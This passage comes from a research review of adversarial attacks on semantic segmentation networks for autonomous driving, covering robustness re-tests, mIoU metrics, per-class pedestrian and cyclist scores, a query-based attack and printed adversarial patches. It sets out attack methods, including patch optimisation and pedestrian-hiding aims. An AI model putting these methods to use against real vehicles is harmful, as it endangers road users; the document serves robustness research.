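The other two are PIR-AT networks, which Croce and colleagues trained on PASCAL VOC from a hardened backbone. Gu and colleagues had not released their SegPGD networks, so the Szeged group trained its own with their code. The group copied the settings of the PGD networks, apparently including the three attack steps. The seven-step SegPGD network that kept 23.1% mIoU in Gu and colleagues' test is therefore probably not among the 22.

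### Ten attacks, one result per image

Four of the attacks come from SEA, the ensemble described in the previous section. The Szeged group used an early version that lacked the class-balanced loss that later proved best at lowering mIoU, so the group's mIoU scores may be slightly too high.

Two attacks are new. Both replace the fixed steps of PGD with Adam, the usual optimiser for training networks. PGD moves every colour value by the same amount at each step. Adam keeps a running average of each value's gradient and of its square. A value whose gradient keeps pointing the same way moves by nearly the full step, and one whose gradient keeps changing sign barely moves. PAdam-CE uses 200 such steps of up to about two levels to raise the cross-entropy. PAdam-Cos instead lowers the cosine similarity between the logits and the correct answer, written as a list with a 1 for the right class of each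 pixel and a 0 for every other class. For an image of $H \times W$ pixels this works out as

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \frac{\sum_a u_{a,y_a}}{\sqrt{HW}\; \|u\|_2}$$

where $u_{a,y_a}$ is the logit of the correct class at pixel $a$ and $\|u\|_2$ is the overall size of all the logits. Take the single pixel from the first section, with logits of 3 for person, 2 for vegetation and 0 for road. Its similarity is $3/\sqrt{13}$, or 0.83. When the attack shifts the logits to 2.4 and 2.6, it drops to 0.68. Every correct logit has the same weight in the sum, however wrong its pixel already is, which avoids the main weakness of cross-entropy.

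The remaining four attacks look for the smallest noise that does a given amount of damage. ALMA prox and PDPGD are similar but use different optimisers. The other two are runs of Dense Adversary Generation (DAG) with different step sizes and up to 200 steps each. The noise from these four attacks can exceed the budget of eight levels, so the group cut it back to the budget when it did.

The SEA, PAdam and DAG attacks alone total up to 2,000 gradient steps per image, whereas Xu and colleagues had based their main results on at most six.

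For every image, the Szeged group then kept the attack that left the fewest correct pixels or the lowest mIoU. The resulting average can be much lower than under any single attack. If one attack leaves 0% on the first image and 2% on the second, and another does the reverse, each averages 1%, but the worst results average 0%. For the mIoU pooled over all images, this method only approximates the worst case, because the attack that lowers one image's score most may not lower the pooled score most.

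The group also left out two steps that had raised scores in earlier tests. Xu and Gu and their colleagues divided each image into overlapping tiles, attacked the tiles and averaged the predictions where they overlapped. On clean images they also averaged in the prediction for the mirrored image. Both steps improve the label map, but mirroring raises only the clean score. Halmosi and colleagues attacked whole Cityscapes images at 1024×512 pixels and scored the raw prediction. This is why an ordinary PSPNet has a clean mIoU of 66.28% here and 74.6% in the study by Xu and colleagues. With the older procedure, the Szeged group could reproduce the published scores.

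### What the Cityscapes networks kept

The table gives PSPNet's results on Cityscapes in per cent. Each cell shows the score on clean images, then the score under attack. Class-wise mIoU is the usual pooled score, and a later part of this section explains the image-wise version.

| Training | Pixel accuracy | Class-wise mIoU | Image-wise mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.09 / 0.00 | 66.28 / 0.00 | 52.57 / 0.00 |
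| DDC-AT, 50% attacked | 92.80 / 0.01 | 63.90 / 0.01 | 50.97 / 0.01 |
| PGD, 50% attacked | 92.52 / 0.03 | 61.85 / 0.04 | 49.14 / 0.02 |
| SegPGD, 50% attacked | 91.77 / 0.01 | 59.71 / 0.01 | 47.27 / 0.01 |
| PGD, 100% attacked | 83.83 / 51.45 | 32.74 / 16.37 | 33.13 / 17.64 |
| SegPGD, 100% attacked | 83.32 / 69.84 | 31.19 / 20.29 | 32.41 / 22.67 |

Under attack, no network trained on batches in which half the images were attacked scores above 0.04% on any measure. An accuracy of 0.01% means about 52 correct pixels in an image of 524,288. The DeepLabv3 networks do no better.

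The Szeged group also measured how much noise such networks withstand before failing. The ordinary networks withstood less than a quarter of a colour level, and those trained with DDC-AT or half-attacked SegPGD batches withstood less than half a level. Ordinary image files cannot store changes that small. Networks trained on fully attacked batches kept some robustness up to about 16 levels.

The fully attacked PGD network has an accuracy of 51.45%. Maag and colleagues found that two street scenes can agree on about half of their pixels, so a network that predicted the same typical street for every picture might score about as well. The SegPGD network is clearly above that level. It beats the PGD network by 18 points of accuracy with almost the same clean score, but by only four points of class-wise mIoU.

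### Why half-attacked batches looked robust

An earlier preprint from Szeged offers a possible explanation. In *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, Halmosi and Jelasity (2023) attacked PSPNets for Cityscapes with PGD and their own attack, CIRA+. Half of CIRA+'s objective is the usual cross-entropy, and the other half pushes the backbone's features towards a random direction, which ruins the input to the layers that assign the labels. The table gives the remaining mIoU.

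| Training | PGD, 6 steps | PGD, 120 steps | CIRA+, 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.1% | 0.64% | 0.42% |
| PGD, 50% attacked | 25.80% | 14.66% | 0.72% |
| DDC-AT, 50% attacked | 28.70% | 14.28% | 0.53% |
| PGD, 100% attacked | 19.01% | 11.32% | 13.79% |

Under PGD, the network trained on fully attacked batches did worse than the one trained on half as many attacked images. Under CIRA+, the fully attacked network did better, and the half-attacked one scored close to zero. Halmosi and Jelasity suspect that half-attacked training causes gradient masking, so that the network's gradients mislead PGD in particular. The ALMA prox results are consistent with this. On many images, the attack could not make 99% of the pixels wrong in the half-attacked networks, however much noise it used, but it could in the fully attacked ones. Halmosi and Jelasity call their explanation speculative and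 leave it for later work.

Later evidence suggests that the gradients were usable and that PGD used them badly. Matyasko and colleagues attacked the DDC-AT network by raising the plain cross-entropy, as PGD does, but with an adaptive step size, 300 steps and a larger noise budget at the start. Their attack reduced the mIoU to 6.4% with noise of one level, while 120 steps of PGD had left it at 14.28% with more than seven times as much noise. Each PGD step was 2.55 levels long, more than twice the total noise in the stronger attack, so PGD may have overshot. The comparison is rough because the two studies prepared their test images differently.

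There is also some disagreement about which part of the training recipe failed. Halmosi and colleagues call the share of attacked images the most decisive factor. Their comparison is nearly controlled, since the two PGD networks use the same three-step attack and settings but differ in that share. Croce and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of attacking a segmentation network during training, and needed more attack steps and more passes over the data to overcome it. One of their networks, trained only on attacked images with two attack steps and 50 passes, also had no robustness. Fully attacked batches therefore seem to be necessary with a three-step attack but not sufficient with a weaker one. Halmosi and colleagues did not test shares between 50% and 100%, and say these are still worth studying.

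### The loss on clean images

The fully attacked networks gain robustness but lose much of their ordinary performance. With SegPGD, class-wise mIoU on clean Cityscapes images falls from 66.28% to 31.19%, while pixel accuracy falls only from 93.09% to 83.32%. The network still labels most pixels correctly because a few classes, such as road and building, fill most of the picture. But an mIoU of 31.19% over 19 classes is what a network would score if it labelled six classes almost perfectly and missed the other thirteen completely.

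Almost all the images a car processes are clean. Installing this network would worsen perception on every journey in exchange for partial protection against an attack that may never come, and the car could easily miss more pedestrians as a result than any attacker would hide.

The loss of clean accuracy may depend more on the training recipe than on training with fully attacked batches. The 2023 preprint includes a PSPNet trained entirely on images attacked with three steps of CIRA+, which scored 54.88% mIoU on clean images and 9.60% under the preprint's strongest combination of attacks. The PSPNet trained entirely on PGD images scored 42.47% and 10.13%. Switching the training attack from PGD to CIRA+ raised clean mIoU by about 12 points and lowered mIoU under attack by about half a point.

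PIR-AT is stronger evidence for the same point. Croce and colleagues trained a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone on PASCAL VOC, using only attacked images, and it reached a clean mIoU of 68.9%. The same architecture reached 24.31% when the Szeged group trained it on batches in which every image was attacked with PGD. Croce's model started from a hardened backbone and trained with half the noise budget and five attack steps instead of three, and the two groups tested differently. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

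### Class-wise and image-wise mIoU

The usual mIoU adds up the pixel counts of each class over all $N$ test images before it divides. Halmosi and colleagues call this the class-wise score, or CmIoU:

$$\text{CmIoU} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} \frac{\sum_{n} TP_{cn}}{\sum_{n} U_{cn}}$$

$TP_{cn}$ counts the correct pixels of class $c$ in image $n$, $U_{cn}$ counts the correct, wrongly added and missed ones together, and $C$ is the number of classes. The image-wise score, NmIoU, divides first and averages afterwards:

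$$\text{NmIoU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\,\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} \frac{TP_{cn}}{U_{cn}}$$

Suppose two test images each contain one pedestrian. Under attack, the network correctly labels all 20,000 pixels of the first pedestrian but none of the 500 pixels of the second, and it labels nothing else "person". The class-wise IoU for "person" is then 20,000 divided by 20,500, or 97.6%, while the image-wise average is 50%, the mean of 100% and 0%.

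The image-wise score can also hide errors. If both pedestrians were in the same picture, their pixels would be pooled again and the score would be 97.6%. This matters on Cityscapes, where pictures contain about seven people on average.

The image-wise score also falls for reasons other than lost objects. Taken literally, the formula divides zero by zero for a class that is in neither the image nor the prediction. The calculation presumably skips such classes, because ordinary networks score above 70% on PASCAL VOC, where most pictures contain only a few objects. But a class that the network wrongly predicts in even a few pixels counts, with an IoU of zero. If a network segments a bird and its background with an IoU of 80% each but also labels two tiny patches "cat" and "sheep", its score for that image is 40%. Those two patches would hardly change the class-wise score.

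### Large objects survive and small ones vanish

On PASCAL VOC, the two averages differ sharply for the PIR-AT networks. The table gives percentage scores with and without attack. ConvNeXt-T is the smaller backbone and ConvNeXt-S is the larger.

| Network | Pixel accuracy | Class-wise mIoU | Image-wise mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ConvNeXt-T | 93.10 / 0.00 | 72.49 / 0.00 | 73.33 / 0.00 |
| PIR-AT, ConvNeXt-T | 92.75 / 71.84 | 72.09 / 32.79 | 74.07 / 13.20 |
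| Ordinary, ConvNeXt-S | 93.78 / 0.00 | 75.40 / 0.00 | 77.08 / 0.00 |
| PIR-AT, ConvNeXt-S | 93.10 / 70.57 | 73.53 / 32.66 | 75.11 / 12.89 |
| SegPGD, 100% attacked, PSPNet | 79.12 / 46.15 | 23.27 / 5.88 | 36.10 / 13.31 |

The smaller PIR-AT network's accuracy under attack is 71.84%, almost the same as the 71.7% that Croce and colleagues measured. Its class-wise mIoU is also close to theirs. The new result is in the last column, where the network keeps less than a fifth of its clean score.

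The SegPGD network in the last row helps to explain the drop. Under attack it has the same image-wise mIoU as the PIR-AT networks, and Halmosi and colleagues found that the scores of individual images are distributed very similarly. Yet the class-wise mIoU of the PIR-AT networks is more than five times as high. On most images they do about as badly as the SegPGD network, and their advantage comes from objects with many pixels. Halmosi and colleagues call this a size bias and conclude that the PIR-AT networks learn to protect the largest objects and sacrifice the small ones.

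They checked this against the predicted label maps. In one example, the attacks delete several small birds, while a large bird in another picture mostly survives, especially in the PIR-AT network. The study does not count how many objects of each size disappeared. Stray patches also lower the image-wise score, so the gap between the two averages alone does not show how much of the loss comes from vanished small objects.

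Leaving out the background, which fills 74% of the pixels on PASCAL VOC, makes all the hardened networks look worse. Under attack, it lowers the accuracy of the smaller PIR-AT network from 71.84% to 52.99% and that of the SegPGD network from 46.15% to 9.06%, so the SegPGD network mostly protects the background. The image-wise scores without background are harder to use because they seem to count the excluded background as a class with a score of zero. Even an ordinary network on clean images drops from 73.33% to 43.10% by this measure, while its class-wise score rises.

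### The opposite gap on Cityscapes

Halmosi and colleagues demonstrated the size bias only for the PIR-AT networks on PASCAL VOC. On Cityscapes, the fully attacked networks show the opposite gap, scoring higher image-wise than class-wise under attack. The SegPGD network scores 20.29% class-wise and 22.67% image-wise, and the PGD network scores 16.37% and 17.64%. The ordinary network on clean images scores much higher class-wise (66.28%) than image-wise (52.57%).

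This doesn't mean that the Cityscapes networks protect small objects, because the two averages also treat rare classes differently. Suppose ten images all contain road, only one contains a train, and a network segments road with an IoU of 90% everywhere but misses the train. Its class-wise mIoU is the average of 90% and 0%, or 45%. Its image-wise mIoU is 90% on nine images and 45% on one, or 85.5% on average. Missing rare classes entirely therefore lowers the class-wise score much more, and this can outweigh the effect of object size. The low clean mIoU of the fully attacked networks is consistent with their missing rare classes, but only per-class scores can show whether people and bicycles are among them.

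### Why different networks fall to different attacks

No attack was the strongest against every network. The next table gives the image-wise mIoU, in per cent, of four DeepLabv3 networks on Cityscapes under some of the single attacks.

| Attack | Ordinary | DDC-AT | PGD, 100% attacked | SegPGD, 100% attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.18 | 49.63 | 33.37 | 32.68 |
| PAdam-CE | 1.39 | 1.09 | 20.66 | 23.11 |
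| PAdam-Cos | 0.00 | 0.64 | 22.58 | 25.40 |
| SEA, Jensen-Shannon loss | 0.67 | 0.74 | 17.15 | 25.14 |
| ALMA prox | 1.87 | 1.35 | 30.86 | 30.53 |
| PDPGD | 1.48 | 11.22 | 32.34 | 31.87 |
| DAG, small steps | 5.48 | 45.29 | 33.51 | 32.80 |
| Worst of all ten | 0.00 | 0.02 | 15.86 | 21.82 |

PAdam-Cos is the best attack on the ordinary network and on DDC-AT, the Jensen-Shannon attack is the best on the fully attacked PGD network, and PAdam-CE is the best on the SegPGD one. DAG with small steps cuts the ordinary network's score by nine tenths but takes only four points off DDC-AT, so testing with that attack alone would make DDC-AT look almost immune. The best single attack leaves DDC-AT with a score of 0.64%, and the ten together leave it with 0.02%.

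Part of the reason is that a network adapts to the attack it trains against. In the 2023 preprint, networks trained on CIRA+ images held up better against CIRA+ than against PGD, while the half-attacked PGD networks held up better against PGD. The attacks also have different goals. ALMA prox looks for noise that ruins 99% of the pixels. On a robust network, that noise probably exceeds the budget, and little of its effect remains after the tester cuts it back.

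How certain a network is also matters, because each loss directs the attack at pixels in a particular range of probability, and networks differ in how many of their pixels lie in that range. Matyasko and colleagues tested this on the DDC-AT network for Cityscapes by varying only the parameter $q$, which sets the range. With a budget of a quarter of a level, $q=-2$ left the lowest pixel accuracy and $q=0$ the lowest mIoU. With a budget of one level, the strongest single setting left 4.1% of pixels correct, and taking the worst result over several settings left 2.0%. They infer that different settings expose different groups of vulnerable pixels.

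### Limits and later tests

Halmosi and colleagues mainly tested networks published by others and trained few variants of their own. Their fully attacked networks all have ResNet-50 backbones, and the paper reports a single trained network for each setting. The preprint suggests that such results can vary, since its fully attacked PGD network kept 10.13% mIoU under a smaller set of attacks, while the one in the 2024 study kept 16.37% under the larger set. The scores are upper bounds, since all ten attacks are white-box and none is designed to hide one chosen object.

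In 2023, Halmosi and Jelasity wrote that noise becomes visible above about four levels and called noise of 7.65 levels "rather visible", but in 2024 their group described noise of up to eight levels as hardly noticeable. The half-attacked networks start to fail below one level, so that result doesn't depend on which description is right.

Neither Xu and colleagues nor Gu and colleagues seem to have published a reply. Two other groups, neither of which cites the 2024 study, have reached the same conclusion about half-attacked training. On PASCAL VOC, Croce and colleagues reduced both the DDC-AT network and the plain adversarially trained network of Xu and colleagues to zero with noise of four levels. In 2026, Matyasko and colleagues confirmed that DDC-AT collapses on Cityscapes. The more favourable result, the 69.84% accuracy of the fully attacked SegPGD network, has had no such check, and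 a newer attack might lower it.

Many later papers still test with few attack steps. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) stops at 20 because earlier work had found this to be enough, especially for comparing networks. That may be true of ordinary networks, which fail quickly, but the ranking of hardened networks can change with more steps. Song and colleagues (2026) also tested with few steps. They trained their networks on the sum of the losses on clean and attacked images, and nobody appears to have run the Szeged attacks on those networks.

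## Results for people, riders and bicycles taken separately

The mIoU on attacked Cityscapes images is an average of nineteen class scores, but studies of hardened networks almost never report the individual scores. Only one paper appears to give the scores for "person", "rider" and "bicycle" for an adversarially trained network, and it used a weak attack. No published study seems to have tested a hardened network against the 2017 "no pedestrians" attack.

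### The one set of class scores

The scores come from *Exploring Robustness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Semantic Segmentation* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021). The networks in that study learn to label street photographs by training on labelled images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V and on unlabelled Cityscapes photographs, for which an earlier version of the network supplies provisional labels.

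Their hardened version also trains on an attacked copy of every image, made with a single FGSM step, so half of the training images are clean, as in DDC-AT. An extra loss term trains the network to give similar outputs for the clean and attacked copies. The ordinary network in the table is BDL, the existing method they built on, so the extra loss term may account for part of the difference.

They computed FGSM noise on a PSPNet and added it to the Cityscapes validation images. They give its strength as 0.25 and 0.5 but don't state the scale. Noise of a quarter of one colour level, computed on another network, would hardly do this much damage, so the unit is probably larger than one colour level. Because the scale is uncertain, the scores can't be compared with results at 8/255. The table gives IoU in per cent.

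| Noise | Network | mIoU | Road | Vegetation | Car | Person | Rider | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | ordinary | 14.6 | 25.4 | 61.3 | 20.7 | 26.7 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | hardened | 32.8 | 88.5 | 77.8 | 75.6 | 48.4 | 18.2 | 17.4 |
| 0.5 | ordinary | 7.1 | 27.8 | 34.1 | 0.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | hardened | 19.1 | 54.0 | 62.0 | 35.3 | 29.1 | 1.4 | 2.9 |

Hardening helped all three classes, but it helped cyclists much less than pedestrians when the noise was stronger. When the noise doubled, the hardened network lost 42% of its mIoU and 40% of its score for persons. It lost 92% of its score for riders and 83% for bicycles, but only 20% for vegetation. At the weaker noise, three other ordinary networks scored 6% to 13% for persons, which was worse than BDL, and none exceeded 2% for riders or 5% for bicycles.

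The result for cyclists also depends on the training images. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with labelled images from SYNTHIA, a virtual city, instead of images from the video game. At the stronger noise, the hardened network scored 22.8% for persons, 7.6% for riders and 15.6% for bicycles. Its mIoU of 18.5%, over 16 classes, was almost the same as before, but its bicycle score was five times as high.

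A stronger attack would probably lower all of these scores, because the noise was generated on another network in a single step, and the hardened network had been trained against the same kind of step. Halmosi and colleagues also found no robustness in the networks they re-tested that had been trained with the half-clean recipe.

None of these studies gives a confusion matrix for a hardened network under attack, so it is unknown whether the missed rider pixels were labelled "person", "vegetation" or something else.

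### What an mIoU of 20% can hide

Halmosi and colleagues report only average scores in the Szeged re-test, so the results for people, riders and bicycles can't be separated. The best Cityscapes score for a hardened PSPNet was an mIoU of 20.29% over 19 classes. For illustration, that average could come from about 20% in every class, from about 77% in five classes and zero in the rest, or from about 24% in sixteen classes and zero for "person", "rider" and "bicycle".

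The hardened network of Yang and colleagues has a real score that is nearly as lopsided. Its mIoU at the stronger noise is 19.1%, close to the Szeged figure, and five classes (sky, building, vegetation, road and car) supply 80% of the total. "Person" ranks sixth. The two networks differ in design, training and attack, so the Szeged network's score may be spread differently across classes.

### No pedestrian-hiding test on a hardened network

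Researchers have tested attacks that delete people from the output of many ordinary networks. These include FCN-8s networks in 2017 and, later, DeepLabv3+ networks attacked by Chen and colleagues and five networks attacked by Maag and colleagues. *Uncertainty-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) deleted the class "person" on Cityscapes to test an attack detector, not a hardened network. Mummadi and colleagues tested hardened networks, but only against untargeted noise and attacks that impose a fixed false scene.

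The nearest substitute is a test in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed, 2022), which introduced ALMA prox. They looked for the smallest noise that makes a network return a typical street scene whatever the camera shows. They built that scene by taking the most common label at each pixel position over all training images and smoothing the result. People cover so little of the images that "person" is unlikely to be the most common label anywhere, so the target scene very probably contains no pedestrians.

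The attack needed noise of 3.64 levels in the median image against a DeepLabv3 hardened with DDC-AT, less than half the usual budget. It needed 1.15 levels against an ordinary DeepLabv3+. The hardened network thus required roughly three times as much noise, although the two networks differ in more than their training. Older attacks would have made the hardened network look far safer. One version of Dense Adversary Generation needed 31.6 levels, and two other methods failed on more than half of the images.

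The test doesn't establish that every pedestrian disappeared, because an attack counted as successful if 99% of the labelled pixels matched the target. In a full 2048×1024 frame, about 21,000 pixels could still differ from it. The distant pedestrian from the first section covers about 4,000 pixels at that resolution, so five pedestrians her size could remain visible after a successful attack. However, an attacker who only wants to hide her doesn't have to replace the street, and may therefore need less noise.

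Rony and colleagues considered erasing a single class, as in the 2017 attack, but decided against it because it wasn't clear which class to erase in general. They also preferred the share of changed pixels to mIoU, which they thought was biased towards small regions, though that bias would be useful in a study of pedestrians.

### SegPAR: a few pixels, chosen class by class

The most recent class-by-class results, in *SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026), are for an attacker with much less access. This attacker sees only the final label map and can query the network at most 1,000 times per image. The attack is designed to change about 5% of the pixels, with no limit on how much each one changes. It sets the red, green and blue values of each chosen pixel to either 0 or 255.

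An earlier attack from the same group, RFPAR, searched the whole image at once and spent most of its queries on a few large or easy regions. SegPAR searches each class separately:

1. The attacker queries the network once with the clean image and notes which pixels it assigns to each class.
2. For each class, a small second network, the agent, receives a crop of the image around those pixels. It proposes which of them to change and to what colour.
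3. The attacker applies the proposals, queries the network again and scores the agent by the change in the label map.
4. The agent learns from these scores. When it stops improving, the attacker keeps the best altered image and starts again from there with a fresh agent.

If the distant pedestrian is the only person in the picture, the attack assigns a separate crop and agent to her 1,000 pixels and aims to change about 50 of them. An attack on the whole image could change pixels on the road instead of hers.

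The score in the third step is also new. RFPAR's score counts every pixel whose label changes, even one that returns to its original class. If a proposal makes 40 more pixels wrong but 30 wrong ones revert, RFPAR's score is 70, while the new score is 10, the net increase in wrong pixels.

To compare classes, Song, Go and colleagues attacked an ordinary DeepLabv3 with their own method and with RFPAR, using the old score for both so that only the search by class differed. Their attack sharply lowered the scores for persons, riders, traffic lights and traffic signs within about 200 queries, much earlier than RFPAR did. They plot these results as curves, but their discussion gives no numbers and doesn't mention bicycles. They report no class scores for hardened networks.

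For hardened networks they report mIoU, which the table shows in per cent on 100 validation images per dataset, before and after the complete attack with the new score. "Standard" means Xu and colleagues' baseline recipe, which trains on half clean and half attacked images.

| Network | Training | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes, attacked | PASCAL VOC, clean | PASCAL VOC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
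| DeepLabv3 | ordinary | 79.8 | 10.1 | 86.1 | 23.8 |
| DeepLabv3 | standard adversarial | 69.3 | 39.4 | 77.5 | 32.6 |
| DeepLabv3 | DDC-AT | 71.0 | 42.8 | 82.8 | 29.7 |
| PSPNet | ordinary | 79.3 | 5.7 | 86.0 | 24.0 |
| PSPNet | standard adversarial | 67.7 | 38.4 | 89.1 | 33.2 |
| PSPNet | DDC-AT | 71.4 | 40.5 | 83.5 | 38.2 |

Adversarial training added 29 to 35 points on Cityscapes but only 6 to 14 on PASCAL VOC. Song, Go and colleagues conjecture that image size is part of the reason, because a larger image gives the attacker more pixels to search. This can't be the whole explanation, since SegPAR did more damage to the ordinary networks on Cityscapes than on PASCAL VOC. The comparison also isn't controlled, because the ordinary networks come from a public software library and the adversarially trained ones from a different training setup.

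Changing the network's design helped about as much as adversarial training. SETR, a transformer without adversarial training, scored 48.1% on Cityscapes under the SegPAR attack and 78.0% on clean images, beating all four adversarially trained networks on both. SegFormer, another transformer, scored 34.1% under attack.

### Why 43% and nearly zero are both correct

In the Szeged re-test, a DeepLabv3 trained with DDC-AT kept 0.04% mIoU on Cityscapes, while what is probably the same published network kept 42.8% under SegPAR. The results are compatible because the two tests measure resistance to different attackers.

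The Szeged attacks use gradients, and a single gradient has an entry for each of the more than six million colour values in a full frame. A SegPAR query returns a label map, but the attacker has to find out by trial which of the changed pixels caused which new labels. The attacker learns far less from a thousand of these trials than from a few hundred gradients.

The noise also differs, because the usual budget of 8/255 allows a small change to every pixel, while SegPAR makes a large change to a few. SegPAR's noise is larger in total, since turning 4.24% of the pixels from mid-grey to black or white gives a root-mean-square change of about 26 levels over the whole image, more than three times what the usual budget permits. DDC-AT trained the network on small changes everywhere, so the network's partial resistance to isolated bright and dark pixels is a real benefit, but it gives little information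 about resistance to faint noise.

The 42.8% is only an upper bound for attacks that change few pixels. On ordinary networks, SegPAR, which has no access to the weights, often did more damage than one gradient-based attack of this kind and nearly as much as another. Song, Go and colleagues infer that better gradient-based attacks have yet to be developed, and they didn't try the existing ones on the hardened networks.

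SegPAR would be hard to use against a moving car, because the attacker needs up to 1,000 runs of the network on the same picture, and the camera will have taken many new pictures by then. The class results are more useful as a warning about what a search aimed at small classes can find.

### Why small, thin and distant objects are harder to protect

The standard training loss averages over pixels, so the classes that cover the most pixels dominate it. Suppose road, building and vegetation together cover 75% of the pixels and riders cover 0.1%. A change to the weights lowers the loss on the three large classes by 0.01 per pixel and raises it on riders by 5, which takes the probability of "rider" from near certainty to below 1%. The large classes lower the average loss by 0.0075 and riders raise it by 0.005, so the average loss falls even though the network now misses every rider.

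Ordinary training faces the same imbalance, but a network can usually learn both the large and the small classes from clean images. Attacked images make the task harder, so the network is more likely to learn some classes poorly. The size bias that the Szeged group found on PASCAL VOC may be an example.

Small objects also consist largely of edges, and Song and colleagues observed in the EroSeg study that edge pixels are among the easiest to disturb. If the distant pedestrian is a rectangle of 20 by 50 pixels, 26% of her pixels lie within two pixels of her outline, compared with 5% for the close pedestrian of 100 by 300 pixels. Every pixel of a bicycle tube three pixels wide lies within two pixels of an edge. Poles are also thin, and their IoU in the hardened network of Yang and colleagues fell from 7.2% to 1.0% when the noise doubled.

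Shrinking the images makes this worse. The Szeged group trained its own Cityscapes networks on images at half the original width and height, so each pedestrian covers a quarter as many pixels. PSPNet and DeepLabv3 then usually compute their labels on a grid eight times coarser than the image and enlarge the result. The distant pedestrian is about two and a half cells wide on that grid, so nearly every cell that contains part of her also contains part of the hedge.

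### Giving rare classes more weight

A shortage of pixels can't be the only cause, because image classifiers show the same pattern on balanced data. CIFAR10 has the same number of images in every class, but *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found larger gaps between the classes after adversarial training than after ordinary training. It warned that relying on an average is dangerous if an important class such as "human" is the weak one. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that classes form groups within which attacks easily make a classifier mistake one class for another. "Person" and "rider" might form such a group in street scenes.

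Researchers have proposed several remedies for classifiers, most of which change how much each class counts in training:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \rho_k(\theta)$$

Here $\rho_k$ is the average loss on attacked images of class $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that class. *WAT* (2023) concentrates on the worst class and sets the weights with the Hedge algorithm, which in its basic form multiplies each weight by $e^{\eta \rho_k}$ after every round and then rescales the weights to sum to one. With two equally weighted classes, losses of 2.0 and 0.5 and $\eta = 1$, the weights become 0.82 and 0.18. *WAT* aims to improve the worst class while lowering the average less than earlier methods do.

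*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) criticises most such methods for choosing their weights by rules of thumb, and proposes optimising the weights and the network together. It also describes CFA, a method that gives each class its own noise budget. Separate budgets are hard to apply to street scenes, because one image contains many classes and the same noise affects all of them. Class weights can be used directly, since the segmentation loss is already a sum over pixels.

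Two segmentation methods come close. *Overfitting of neural nets under class imbalance* (2019) computes the training noise only from the rare class. If that class were pedestrians, the noise would push "person" towards the background and never the reverse, so training would leave a wider margin before the "person" label flips. The method was designed to help networks recognise unseen examples of a rare class, not to resist an attacker.

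EroSeg also gives foreground pixels extra weight, although on Cityscapes its rule wouldn't favour a cyclist over a building. Song and colleagues added the weight because attacking the foreground alone did more damage than attacking all pixels. They tested weights from 0.4 to 0.9, but only on PASCAL VOC and only to find the strongest attack. Their scores for hardened networks are averages over all classes.

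Nobody appears to have published person, rider and bicycle scores for a Cityscapes network trained on attacked images with extra weight on those classes. Such a network would probably detect more people who aren't there, as happened in *MetaFusion* when the decision rule favoured rare classes on clean images. Class weights also don't balance near and distant people, so a developer could instead weight each person's pixels by the inverse of that person's size, as the iIoU score does. Cityscapes already includes the individual outlines of persons, riders and bicycles needed for this.

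## Printed patches and attacks made on another network

Even if training gave pedestrians more weight, the network would still train against faint noise over the whole image. An attacker can add such noise only from inside the car's software, but hanging a poster beside the road requires no such access. Although the poster fills only a small part of the camera picture, the attacker can change the colours there as much as a printer allows. An attacker without the car's weights can also compute noise on a different network, or tamper with the training images before the car's network is trained.

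### A poster that works from many positions

An adversarial patch is a printed or pasted pattern meant to fool a network. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) tested patches on Cityscapes images, on billboards in a driving simulator and on a real street. They attacked PSPNet and three networks fast enough for real-time use (ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet), none of which had been hardened against attack.

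A poster looks different in every frame. It grows as the car approaches, and its brightness changes with the light. A method called Expectation Over Transformation (EOT) includes such changes in the optimisation:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,\zeta,\,\eta}\Big[L\big(f(g(x,\, \zeta(\delta),\, \eta)),\; y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the patch, $\zeta$ is a random change to its appearance, $\eta$ is its size and position, and $g$ pastes it into the image $x$. The attacker tries the patch under many random combinations of $\zeta$ and $\eta$ and adjusts its colours to raise the average loss. On Cityscapes, Nesti and colleagues varied the size between 80% and 120% and moved the patch's centre by up to half its width and height. Two other terms in the objective keep the patch smooth and its colours printable.

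They also ran into the familiar weakness of cross-entropy, that pixels which are already wrong dominate the gradient. They ignored the pixels under the patch, split the rest into correct and wrong ones, and scaled the two gradients to the same length before adding them:

$$\nabla_\delta L = \gamma\, \frac{\nabla_\delta L_{correct}}{\|\nabla_\delta L_{correct}\|_2} + (1-\gamma)\, \frac{\nabla_\delta L_{wrong}}{\|\nabla_\delta L_{wrong}\|_2}$$

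The attack weights the loss on correct pixels by $\gamma$, the share of pixels that the network still labels correctly. This weight doesn't depend on the size of the loss on the wrong pixels. Against ICNet, the attack levelled off after about 25 passes over the training images, while an attack using plain cross-entropy was still improving slowly after 200.

The table gives the mIoU on the Cityscapes validation images in per cent. Cells with three numbers give, in order, the results for a patch of random colours, the EOT patch, and a patch that the attacker optimised for one fixed position without any variation. The three patch sizes cover 2.1%, 3.8% and 8.6% of the image.

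| Network | No patch | 150×300 pixels | 200×400 pixels | 300×600 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 78 | 70 / 58 / 54 | 67 / 50 / 45 | 60 / 38 / 28 |
| BiSeNet | 69 | 63 / 45 / 39 | 61 / 29 / 21 | 54 / 19 / 5 |
| DDRNet | 78 | 73 / 65 / 55 | 71 / 59 / 42 | 65 / 45 / 9 |
| PSPNet | 79 | 76 / 42 / 33 | 73 / 23 / 0 | 67 / 1 / 0 |

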